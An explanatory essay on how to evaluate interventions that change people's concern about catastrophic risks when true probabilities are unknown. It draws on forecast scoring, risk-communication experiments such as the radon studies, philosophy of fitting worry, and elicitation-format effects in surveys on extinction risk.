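# Judging whether concern about catastrophic risks is well calibrated when the true probabilities are unknown

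## Why success is hard to judge when the true probability is unknown

Nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) could all kill people on a scale with little or no precedent, so nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is. People still have to decide how seriously to take these dangers, and there is reason to think they do it badly. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a well-known error in which people give a near-zero probability too much weight when a question draws attention to it, and too little or none the rest of the time. A debiasing intervention is training, a message, a display or an event meant to correct a systematic error in judgement. The interventions discussed here target concern, meaning a person's whole response to a risk (judged probability, judged severity, worry,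 priority, and willingness to pay or act).

Suppose a training session on global risks raises a group's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe this century from 0.1% to 1%. The organisers might report that participants have stopped neglecting the danger. A sceptic could answer that an afternoon of talk about disaster makes disaster feel more likely, and that the session would have raised the estimate just as much if the true risk were one in a million. The tenfold rise is consistent with both explanations. Checking which estimate is closer to the true probability would settle the matter, but that probability is unknown.

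### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters worked out long ago how to judge probabilities for events that repeat. Their forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 10% of the events given a 10% chance occur. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way at the US Weather Bureau. When the stated chance of rain was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, which is about right. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecaster could tell wetter periods from drier ones but was far too sure of rain in the wetter ones, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

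Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing about tomorrow. Brier therefore proposed a score that also rewards telling one day from another. In the yes/no version now in general use, which the tutorial *Brier Score* sets out, it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

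Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice as large. Ten real forecasts in his paper, covering three wet periods and seven dry ones, scored 0.19 on that scale. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster had some skill.

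The score also gives people no incentive to misreport their beliefs. If someone believes the probability is p but reports q, their expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". The term (q − p)² causes a problem later because the square of a small gap is a very small number.

### Why both fail for rare, unrepeated events

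Suppose one person puts the yearly risk of some catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. The chance of a century without the catastrophe is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99.0%, on the lower figure and 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, on the higher. A quiet century is therefore only about 1.09 times as likely on the lower figure. An observer who began by thinking the two figures equally likely would end up giving the lower one a 52% chance of being right. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in its favour would take about 3,300 quiet years. For the training group's two figures, 0.1% and 1% per century, a quiet century is even weaker evidence, with a factor of about 1.009.

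A record with no catastrophes can rule out high risks. If the yearly risk were above about 3%, the chance of a hundred years without an event would be less than 5%. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2000) examines arguments that certain physics experiments are safe because similar events have already happened in nature without disaster. Kent insists that such arguments give only an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it, and the true risk could be exactly zero.

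The Brier score also barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.01%, though they differ a hundredfold. On a scale from 0 to 1, their penalties are 0.0001 and 0.00000001 if nothing happens, and 0.980 and 0.9998 if the catastrophe happens. Karger and colleagues prefer the logarithmic score, in which the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. After a catastrophe, the two forecasts would receive penalties of 4.6 and 9.2, and a forecast of zero would receive an infinite penalty. But the log score clearly separates the forecasts only after a catastrophe, and nobody would be alive to calculate it after an extinction. If nothing happens, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.0001.

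In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a long record on other questions could not, in practice, expose a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it faithfully, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecaster answers a different set of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the log score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for the faithful one to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

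Those totals are so high largely because they assume that the two people answer different questions, so luck in which questions each person gets can obscure the small difference in skill. If both people answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels and the number falls to roughly a hundred thousand under either score. If all the questions concern events with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand are enough. A habit of exaggerating small risks is therefore detectable in principle for events that are rare but recur. This correction doesn't resolve the essay's other objection, that skill at forecasting elections or floods may not carry over to a kind of event that has never occurred.

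Even when rare events recur, the percentage of correct forecasts can be a misleading measure of skill. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 predictions of "tornado" or "no tornado", and more than 96% were correct. Critics soon noticed that a person who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time, as Ebert and Milne (2022) recount in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*. Yet 28 of Finley's 100 tornado warnings came true, about 15 times as many as expected by chance, so he did have some skill. To measure it, Ebert and Milne recommend the Peirce skill score, which is the share of tornadoes that were predicted minus the share of tornado-free cases in which the forecaster gave a false warning. Finley scores 28/51 − 72/2,752, or about 0.52, and the person who always says "no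 tornado" scores zero. The score can't be calculated for a catastrophe that has never happened, because the first share would be zero divided by zero.

Judging forecasters only by whether they predicted the disasters that happened is misleading, because it favours those who always predict the worst. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" who added a large constant to each of the same forecasts. Over all cases, the average error was 0.64 for the good forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Over the most extreme 5% of outcomes, it was 1.35 for the good forecaster and 1.16 for the extremist. Public reputations form in a similar way. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press credited economists who had predicted it with superior foresight, but showed little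 interest in their other predictions. An evaluator who looked only at disasters would conclude that any training that made people more pessimistic had improved their judgment.

Scoring also has a mathematical limit when forecasts are about size, such as how many people the next pandemic will kill. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that expected scores cannot distinguish between forecasts by their far tails, the part of a forecast that covers the most extreme outcomes. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the result by showing that, for a given proper score, a forecast can come arbitrarily close to the best expected score and still be wrong about the tail. This is possible because outcomes land in the far tail so rarely that even a large error there barely changes the average score.

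AI is an especially clear example of the problem. Engineers can check a flood model against flood records, but the workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that the catastrophes AI risk models describe have not occurred, and that records of near misses are poor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that forecasters also have no track record on predicting artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work), because it has not arrived. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests that researchers can still test some of a model's assumptions even when they cannot test its final answer. Human judgement can be partly tested in a similar way.

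### Coherence, correspondence and usefulness

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond argued that researchers had been evaluating human judgement by two different standards, often without saying which. One is correspondence, which is how well a judgement fits the facts it is about, and the other is coherence, which is how well a person's judgements fit together under the rules of probability. Calibration and the Brier score measure correspondence, whereas coherence can be assessed without knowing any outcomes. *Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) quotes Hammond's remark that, for a researcher who studies coherence, "no test of empirical accuracy may be available in principle or fact".

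That makes coherence attractive for catastrophes, and it is also somewhat connected to accuracy. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) proves a theorem linking coherence to not being beaten by a rival forecast under any proper score. For example, someone might give a catastrophe a 1% chance and its absence a 98% chance, leaving 1% unaccounted for, while a rival gives 1.5% and 98.5%. The rival's total squared error across both statements is slightly lower whether the catastrophe happens (1.94045 against 1.9405) or not (0.00045 against 0.0005). An evaluator can therefore know today that the rival's forecast is more accurate by this measure.

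But the training group's judgements might have been coherent at both the start and end of the afternoon. A participant who gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and its absence 99.9% is coherent, and so is one who says 1% and 99%. Checking for coherence can reveal that a set of judgements contains an error somewhere, but it can't show which of the coherent estimates is right.

Dunwoody thinks Hammond's two standards are incomplete and adds a pragmatic one, which is whether the judgement helps the person reach their goals. For a group deciding how to spend money, this can matter more than the exact probability. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 0.5%, raising the estimate from 0.1% to 1% changes the decision. If it is worth its cost at any risk above 0.01%, the group should buy it at either estimate, so the training made no practical difference.

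The pragmatic standard is also the easiest to abuse. A trainer who thinks the public does too little about pandemics could count any rise in alarm as a success because it seems useful. Karger and colleagues discuss a similar temptation, for forecasters to round up small risks because policymakers ignore anything below 1%. They argue that forecasters should instead report what they believe, teach policymakers to take small numbers seriously, and keep accuracy strictly separate from advocacy. Evaluators need the same separation, because showing that a group now judges risks more accurately takes different evidence from showing that it acts more sensibly.

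### Standards for cases without an answer key

Catastrophes are not the only field where the right answer stays out of reach. Nobody can look up the correct grade for an essay or the correct sentence for a burglary, yet some teachers and judges are plainly better than others. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, who measured all the standards described here in the same people, call coherence and correspondence gold standards. For cases where these are unavailable they take two "silver standards" from earlier work by Einhorn and by Weiss and Shanteau. One is consistency: a good judge treats like cases alike. The other is discrimination: a good judge treats unlike cases differently. (Karger and colleagues also write of silver standards, but they mean something else, namely how well forecasters predict one another's answers.)

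Inconsistent probability estimates can reveal errors even when outcomes are unknown. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 family doctors read 45 patient descriptions and estimated the probability of heart failure in each. Five of the patients appeared twice. The doctor's two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other in 62% of the repeats, but differed by more than 20 points in 13%. At least one estimate in each of those widely differing pairs was badly off, regardless of what happened to the patient.

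Consistency and discrimination are each easy to achieve alone. A person who answers "1%" to everything is perfectly consistent, while one who assigns wildly different numbers at random makes many distinctions, though worthless ones. Meeting both standards is harder because the differences in a person's answers must follow differences in the cases. For concern about catastrophes, discrimination means the ability to respond more strongly to real or larger risks than to false or smaller ones. The training group's single pair of medians can't show whether people did that. If the organisers had also asked about a hazard that the session gave people no reason to fear, they would have known whether that estimate also rose tenfold.

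Perfect scores on both silver standards would not show whether someone's estimates are too high or too low overall. A person whose estimates are all a hundred times too high can still rank every hazard correctly and give the same figures a week later.

### What "the right probability" could mean

The argument so far has assumed that a true probability exists but is unknown. That assumption is open to dispute for an event that can happen only once, and what it means for concern to be well calibrated depends on whether the assumption is true.

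On the most familiar view, the right probability is a frequency in a reference class, a set of comparable cases, and concern is calibrated when it matches that frequency. Asteroid risk comes close to fitting this view. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. For other risks, the frequency depends heavily on which class is chosen. The chance of nuclear war could be estimated from years since 1945, crises between nuclear-armed states, or rivalries between great powers. Each gives a different frequency, and the training group's 1% might be too high by one and too low by another.

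Another view is that the right probability is the degree of belief that the available evidence supports. It changes as evidence comes in, and people can get it wrong even if the event never happens. Judging it this way requires a lot of evidence, including evidence about how well experts reason. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a physicist calculates a risk of one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious flaw, and the risk in those flawed cases would be one in ten thousand. The flawed cases alone add one in ten million to the overall risk, a hundred times the physicist's figure. A participant whose estimate is higher than the published calculation may therefore be reasoning well.

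The evidence may also be consistent with more than one probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives the example of a die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star and as many as four could, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Extrapolating from the visible faces gives one in three. Lohn proposes that experts report separately how sure they are that a catastrophe will happen, how sure they are that it will not, and how much they do not know. An estimate of 1% could come from someone who is 99% sure that there will be no catastrophe, or from someone who assigns 90% to not knowing and most of the remaining 10% to safety. A survey that collects only a percentage would record these different views as the same answer.

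On the strictest view, there is no right probability for a single event, only personal degrees of belief that must be coherent. "Calibrated concern about nuclear war" would then mean nothing more than coherent concern. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian, someone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, always expects to be well calibrated. If two such people face a long series of similar hazards, and one gives each hazard a probability of 0.1% while the other gives each 1%, both expect the long-run results to match their own estimate, and at least one of them is wrong. Neither can detect the mistake by checking that their beliefs are coherent, which is why Dawid thought the theorem destructive for coherence as a complete theory of good judgement.

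The evidential reading is the most workable one for judging an intervention, because the frequency reading covers too few of the hazards in question and coherence alone would allow almost any estimate. On the evidential reading, whether the training session improved participants' estimates depends on why those estimates changed. A move to 1% may well be an improvement if participants learned about past false alarms in nuclear warning systems and reasoned from there. It is not an improvement if they moved because the room was dark and the photographs were frightening, even if a perfectly informed person would also give 1%.

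## Deciding what the intervention should improve

An evaluator has to decide what the training session should improve before collecting any data. The organisers might want people to estimate probabilities better, to worry more, or to spend money on prevention, and success at one of these can be failure at another. The choice of measure can also determine which intervention looks best. *Conventional Wisdom on Risk Communication and Evidence from a Field Experiment* (Johnson and Fisher, 1989) compared ways of informing householders about radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes from the ground and can cause lung cancer. No version did best on every test of how people perceived the risk, so an evaluator who chose the test after seeing such results could influence which version came out best.

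### The parts of concern

Concern has at least six parts, and different standards can apply to each. A probability judgment is reasonable if the evidence supports it. A severity judgment depends partly on facts that evidence can also support, such as how many people a pandemic would kill, and partly on values, such as whether someone counts the loss of future generations. Worry is harder to assess, and philosophers disagree about what would make it correct.

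The priority a hazard deserves depends on how it compares with other problems, so people can get it wrong by misjudging either the hazard or those problems. How much people are willing to pay should depend on how much harm the payment would prevent, and on their values and income. Action makes sense only if it reduces the risk and the person accepts what they would have to give up. A family that thinks nuclear war is quite likely may reasonably do nothing about it if nothing it could do would help.

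A questionnaire that adds these parts into a single score can hide the change that matters. If a session corrects people's exaggerated probability estimates but also frightens them, the total might not change.

### Expected loss, and why people may rightly differ

The usual benchmark for spending is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a hazard has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a million people. The expected loss is 100 deaths a year, and a programme that halves the chance would reduce it to 50. The programme would save nobody in almost every year, but if the risk stayed constant for 10,000 years, it would prevent about half a million deaths on average. A government that spends up to $5 million to prevent one expected death elsewhere should, by the same standard, pay up to $250 million a year for this programme.

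The answer depends on the probability. The programme prevents 5 expected deaths and is worth $25 million if the true chance is 1 in 100,000, but it prevents 500 and is worth $2.5 billion if the chance is 1 in 1,000. An evaluator who doesn't know the true chance can still apply the benchmark to a participant's own figures. Someone who accepts the 1-in-10,000 chance, the million deaths and the $5 million standard, but thinks $1 million a year is too much for the programme, has to explain why their judgement differs from the benchmark.

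A government could spend the same money on either of two options. A programme to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would kill a million people would prevent an expected 50 deaths a year, while road safety work would prevent 40 deaths a year for certain. Someone who counts all expected deaths equally would choose the programme. Someone else might accept every number and still choose the roads, believing that a government should put near-certain rescues ahead of unlikely ones. A third person might favour the programme more strongly than the numbers require, because a million deaths at once could also destroy the institutions that survivors need. The first two disagree about values and the third adds a claim about consequences, but none of them has misjudged the probability. A fourth person who chooses the roads because the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-million chance is making a claim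 about probability, which evidence could show to be wrong.

The same holds for risks to individuals. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same added risk of death means something very different to a 9-year-old and a 90-year-old, because their background risks are far apart. If people have similar probability estimates after an intervention but still differ in how concerned they are, that difference isn't necessarily an error.

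### Whether worry can be proportionate

Philosophers call an emotion "fitting" when it matches its object, as fear matches something dangerous. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguished whether an emotion is fitting from whether it is useful or morally good. They called it the "moralistic fallacy" to infer that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it, or fitting because it would be right. Yao replies that many ordinary moral criticisms of emotions survive this argument. The distinction still matters to an evaluator, because evidence that worry makes people prepare doesn't show that the worry fits the danger.

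Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, examines which kind of probability fear should depend on. In one example, an investor's broker calls to say that the market has crashed, and then the phone dies. The investor's money is already either lost or safe, so there is no longer an objective chance of losing it, but fear still seems reasonable. Blatter concludes that fear is warranted when a person's evidence justifies some real degree of belief in harm to something they value. This conclusion is useful for catastrophes because people have evidence about them even though nobody knows the objective chance.

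Blatter's condition covers whether fear is reasonable, but not how much fear is reasonable. Armitage (2024), in *The Nature and Rationality of Worry*, argues that the intensity of worry should be proportional to how likely and how bad the person believes the outcome to be. Armitage describes someone who worries about burglary after several break-ins nearby. A week later, this person has learned nothing new but can't sleep or stop thinking about it. The beliefs are still reasonable and haven't changed, but the worry is now out of proportion to them. Worrying too little, given one's beliefs, is the same kind of mistake.

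Anxiety can't be literally proportional to the harm, since nobody can feel a million times more anxious about a million deaths than about one. Some philosophers also doubt that the facts alone determine how much emotion is fitting. In *Affective Engagement*, Pál-Wallin argues that fit depends on what the particular person cares about and is committed to. In *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, Fritz (2021) argues that because so many outcomes are both bad and uncertain, fitting anxiety almost inevitably conflicts with the anxiety that is good for a person. *Unfitting Absent Emotion* (Fritz, 2023) suggests that the world may merit more emotion than anyone could feel. But in *Why Fittingness Is Only Sometimes Demand-Like*, Fritz defends the view that a fitting emotion is sometimes only permitted, not required, and that apathy can be fitting too. If that is right, a calm participant who gives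 a catastrophe a sensible probability hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Worry about one danger may also reduce worry about another. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, apply the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a finite pool of worry. They fear that vivid stories about Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, draw worry away from climate change. An evaluator who asks about only one hazard would miss any such effect.

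Worry can therefore serve as a limited measure. An evaluator can check whether each person worries more about the hazards they consider more likely and more severe, and whether evidence supports those beliefs. But no theory of fittingness determines which score on a five-point worry scale is correct.

### Seven criteria for risk messages

Researchers who study warnings about ordinary hazards have faced a similar choice of targets. In *Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages*, Weinstein and Sandman (1993) proposed seven criteria for judging messages about the size of a risk, and illustrated each with data from a test of ways to explain radon risk. Some of the criteria require more knowledge of the risk than others.

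| Criterion | Question about the audience | What the evaluator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Do people understand the content? | The content of the message |
| Agreement | Do people accept its interpretation or advice? | The content of the message |
| Dose-response consistency | Do people exposed to more of a hazard respond more strongly? | Who has the higher exposure |
| Hazard-response consistency | Do people facing a riskier hazard respond more strongly than people facing a less risky one? | Which hazard is riskier |
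| Uniformity | Do people at the same level of risk respond alike? | Who faces the same risk |
| Audience evaluation | Do people find the message helpful, accurate and clear? | Nothing about the risk |
| Types of failure | When the message fails, are the failures mostly of the more acceptable kind? | Which responses are errors, and which errors are worse |

None of the first six requires an exact probability. Comprehension is worth checking even for simple messages. *The Evolving Field of Risk Communication* (2020) describes a medicine leaflet that showed a pregnant woman with a red slash across her, which some readers thought meant the product was a contraceptive.

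The two consistency criteria require only a ranking of risks, which an evaluator can often produce by describing larger and smaller versions of the same catastrophe. Ranking different catastrophes is harder, because experts may disagree about whether, say, AI or engineered pandemics pose the greater risk. Uniformity suits probability estimates better than spending or worry, where people may rightly differ even about global catastrophes that threaten nearly everyone. Even agreement on probabilities may only reflect that the group has just heard the same lecture. The last criterion requires the most knowledge, as well as a value judgement about how many false alarms to accept for each missed danger.

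### What the radon experiments measured

A later experiment shows how much the conclusion can depend on the criterion. In *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation*, Sandman, Weinstein and colleagues (1998) asked 1,402 American homeowners to read a news story about radiation in an imaginary neighbourhood and imagine living there. In one version, the source was natural radon, and the lifetime lung cancer risk was 40 in 1,000. In another, the risk was only 1 in 100,000, but the source was sand from a nuclear waste site that someone had illegally used to make concrete, and the official in charge seemed untrustworthy. A third version had the same low risk but a natural source and no scandal.

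Some people received only the risk figure. Others also received a chart with a "risk ladder", which showed their own radiation level among higher and lower levels, the official level for taking action, and comparisons with other risks. Another group received no risk figure, only a comparison with normal background radiation (20 times higher for radon, 200 times lower for nuclear waste). The researchers added up each person's answers to four questions, about danger, the chance of cancer, concern and fright, to give a threat score between 4 and 23.

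| Story and lifetime risk | Risk figure only | Figure and chart | Background comparison only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radon, 40 in 1,000 | 13.88 | 15.76 | 16.45 |
| Nuclear waste, 1 in 100,000 | 12.57 | 10.45 | 10.94 |
| Natural source, 1 in 100,000 | 9.76 | 7.63 | no such group |

With the risk figure alone, a 4,000-fold difference in risk between radon and nuclear waste changed the threat score by only 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Average willingness to act, measured on a separate scale, was almost the same for both. The scandal, which had no bearing on the cancer risk, added nearly 3 points to the threat score. The chart raised the score for radon and lowered it for both low risks, so it did more than make people generally more alarmed or more relaxed. It was a clear success on the criterion of hazard-response consistency.

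The chart did less well at changing people's willingness to act. It made them significantly less willing to act against the two low risks, but not significantly more willing to act against radon. An evaluator who only wanted to get homes repaired might have called the chart a failure.

The threat score combines the perceived chance of cancer with fright, so it can't show whether people judged the probability better. The success of the background comparison is also a little worrying, because that group learned nothing about how likely the radiation was to hurt them. Sandman and colleagues concede that such comparisons can mislead, since 20 times a harmless level may still be harmless. The ladder has a similar weakness. In earlier experiments, moving a reading from one-quarter to three-quarters of the way up the ladder had about the same effect on perceived threat as doubling the actual risk.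 A designer could use that to correct people's responses or to distort them. The radon researchers knew which direction was correct because they had the cancer figures, but nobody has equivalent figures for nuclear war.

Audience ratings would not have revealed the problem either. People rated the background comparison less clear than the chart (3.10 against 3.46 out of 4), but both changed threat scores by similar amounts.

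### Understanding instead of agreement

Agreement is the easiest of the seven criteria to mistake for better judgement. If a trainer tells a group that the chance of catastrophe is 1% and most of them later say 1%, the message has persuaded them, but a figure of 0.01% might have persuaded them just as well. One way to test this is to give different groups different figures, each with an equally polished argument. If every group adopts the figure it heard, agreement measures the trainer's influence. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only when someone has independently established that the message is accurate, as scientists can for a radon reading.

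*Improving Risk Communication* (1989), a report by the US National Research Council, counts risk communication in public debate as successful if it improves the understanding of the people involved and satisfies them that they are adequately informed, within the limits of available knowledge. They don't have to adopt the communicator's view or even make the best decision. The report also rejects behaviour change as a test of informed choice, because a fully informed person may still decide to smoke or skydive. Conversely, an anti-drug campaign built on appeals from sports stars may influence teenagers without teaching them anything new about drugs.

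Satisfaction is the weaker half of this definition, since a confident but misleading speaker can also leave people feeling well informed, so evaluators should measure it separately from knowledge. *Communicating radon risk effectively*, a study for the US Environmental Protection Agency, separately assessed how much 2,300 homeowners learned, whether their perception of the risk was consistent with their home's radon level, and whether they felt they had enough information to decide what to do. A one-page fact sheet did poorly on all three. For the catastrophe training, evaluators could test understanding by asking participants why estimates of the risk of nuclear war differ so much, and what evidence would raise or lower them.

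*Need to Know* (Fischhoff, 2000) proposes determining how much people need to understand by working backwards from the choice they face. The evaluator identifies which facts would most affect that choice, finds out what people already know, gives them the most important missing facts, and checks whether their remaining misunderstandings are acceptable.

Fischhoff's main example is an operation to clear an artery that carries blood to the brain. Researchers simulated a population of patients with different medical prospects and different values, all of whom would benefit from the surgery if it carried no risk. They then added the risks and recalculated whether each patient should go ahead. The risk of immediate death would lead about 15% to decline, the risk of a stroke caused by the surgery another 5%, and the risk of facial paralysis a further 3%. There are many other complications, but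 few would change many patients' decisions. A doctor with limited time should therefore concentrate on explaining those three risks. The doctor can't judge the explanation by how many patients accept the operation, because patients with different values should choose differently.

The same method works for the programme that halves a yearly risk of a million deaths. Suppose it costs $200 million a year and the government will pay $5 million per expected death prevented. The programme must then prevent at least 40 expected deaths a year, which it does if the yearly chance of catastrophe is at least 8 in 100,000. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 should therefore support it, and would still support it if they raised that estimate. But if they learned that the programme cuts the risk by only a quarter, they should oppose it, because it would prevent only 25 expected deaths a year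 by their estimate. A lesson on how well the programme works would therefore be more useful to them than more teaching on how likely the catastrophe is.

### Writing the prediction down first

The National Research Council advises organisations to set explicit objectives for risk communication, including what changes, if any, they expect in people's beliefs or actions. Evaluators should apply this advice by pre-registering their plan, which means filing it publicly before collecting data. The plan should state which part of concern the intervention targets, which direction that part should move for each hazard, and what result would count as failure.

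*Communicating Radon Risk*, a pre-registered experiment in Ireland, shows the kind of pattern to look for. Adding a "moderate" category to a radon map raised perceived risk only where the actual risk was moderate. If it had raised perceived risk everywhere, the average would still have gone up, but the new category would not have helped people tell one area from another.

When nobody knows the true probability of a risk, predictions about which way people's estimates should move have to be based on the evidence the intervention provides. Suppose a training session covers past false alarms in nuclear warning systems, reports that astronomers have ruled out an impact by an asteroid recently in the news, and leaves out volcanic eruptions. Estimates for nuclear war should rise among people who hadn't known about the false alarms and stay about the same among those who had, so the organisers need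 to test for that knowledge beforehand. Estimates for the asteroid should fall, and estimates for eruptions should barely change. The organisers could decide in advance to call the session a failure if the asteroid estimate doesn't fall, or if the median estimate for eruptions rises by a factor more than half as large as the one for nuclear war.

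## Asking for very small probabilities in more than one format

All of those predictions concern numbers that participants write down. The way organisers ask for a number, which researchers call the elicitation format, can change the answer far more than a training session is likely to. Formats include percentages, "1 in X" figures and lists of ranges, and one belief should in principle produce the same probability in each.

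### The tournament and its public survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had top accuracy records on short-term questions whose answers are now known. They estimated the chances of disasters from nuclear weapons, disease and AI by several dates up to 2100. They first answered in private and then debated with teammates online, and the organisers paid cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

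Months of debate changed the estimates only modestly. The institute's research director said in an interview that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

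The institute also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates. Bridget Williams, who helped write up the results, says they were largely from the UK and the US. When asked for percentages, they gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

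| Event by 2100 | Median when asked for a percentage | Median when asked for "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For comparison, the months of debate changed the AI experts' median by a factor of two. Changing the question moved the public's answers by about as much as the gap between the most and least worried people in the tournament. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the 95th percentile estimate was between 66,500 and 489,000 times the 5th percentile estimate, depending on the category of risk and excluding answers of zero.

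A gap this large matters for any decision based on expected loss. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1-in-30-million chance means about 270. At least one answer must also be badly wrong, because when two estimates of the same probability differ by a factor of R, at least one is off by a factor of √R or more, whatever the true probability is. For the two medians on extinction from any cause, √R is about 870.

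People's comparisons between hazards were much more consistent. The median for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the median for AI in the first survey and twice the median for AI in the second. Either format may therefore help an evaluator learn whether people think one danger is larger than another, even if neither shows how large they think the dangers are.

### Separating the format from the examples

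The public survey can't show why the answers changed, because the second questionnaire introduced the new format and the ten examples together. The percentage question always came first, so some people may also have reconsidered simply because they were answering a second time.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested a replication that could help separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. One group would see tiny probabilities written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. Another would see "1 in X" examples of mostly common events, with nothing rarer than the 1-in-100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident. The second group should give lower estimates of extinction risk if the format was the main cause of the original survey's result, and the first group should if the examples were.

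Earlier experiments on more ordinary hazards suggest that the response scale and comparisons with other risks both affect people's estimates. In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, Persoskie and Downs (2015) asked people to estimate the chances of unlikely events on different numerical scales, including "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates, and showing people the probabilities of other risks did not reduce that effect. The comparisons reduced gross overestimates of rare events and changed estimates for more common ones less, but they did not make people's numerical estimates agree better with their ratings of the same risks on other scales.

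The institute's own follow-up shows how strongly examples can influence people's answers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when his team removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. He thought they might be very poor at judging small probabilities, or they might have been using the bottom of the list to say that the risk is tiny. In the second case, they have a fairly clear opinion, but the number they give depends mostly on which examples the researcher listed.

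When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, nobody had tried the "1 in X" format on the tournament's experts or superforecasters. One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that the original shift was six orders of magnitude, so even a much smaller one could still matter. If the format lowered an expert's 3% by a factor of 1,000, the new answer would be about 1 in 33,000.

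### How a format changes an answer

One likely mechanism is anchoring, in which people's answers shift towards a number or scale they have just seen. People mostly see percentages in settings such as elections and weather forecasts, where figures between 5% and 95% are normal, so 1% feels like the bottom of the scale. They see "1 in X" used for lotteries and lightning, where X is often in the millions. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write "1%" in one survey and "1 in 10 million" in another, meaning the same thing both times. Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI in an interview and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

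Rounding can distort people's reports of very small probabilities. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a July 2018 survey in which 395 Americans typed in a percentage chance that humanity would go extinct within 50 years. Decimals were allowed, but only 5% of respondents gave an answer between 0% and 1%, while 34% answered 0% and 19% answered 1%. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in 100,000 overstates it a thousandfold by answering 1%, and claims that extinction is impossible by answering 0%.

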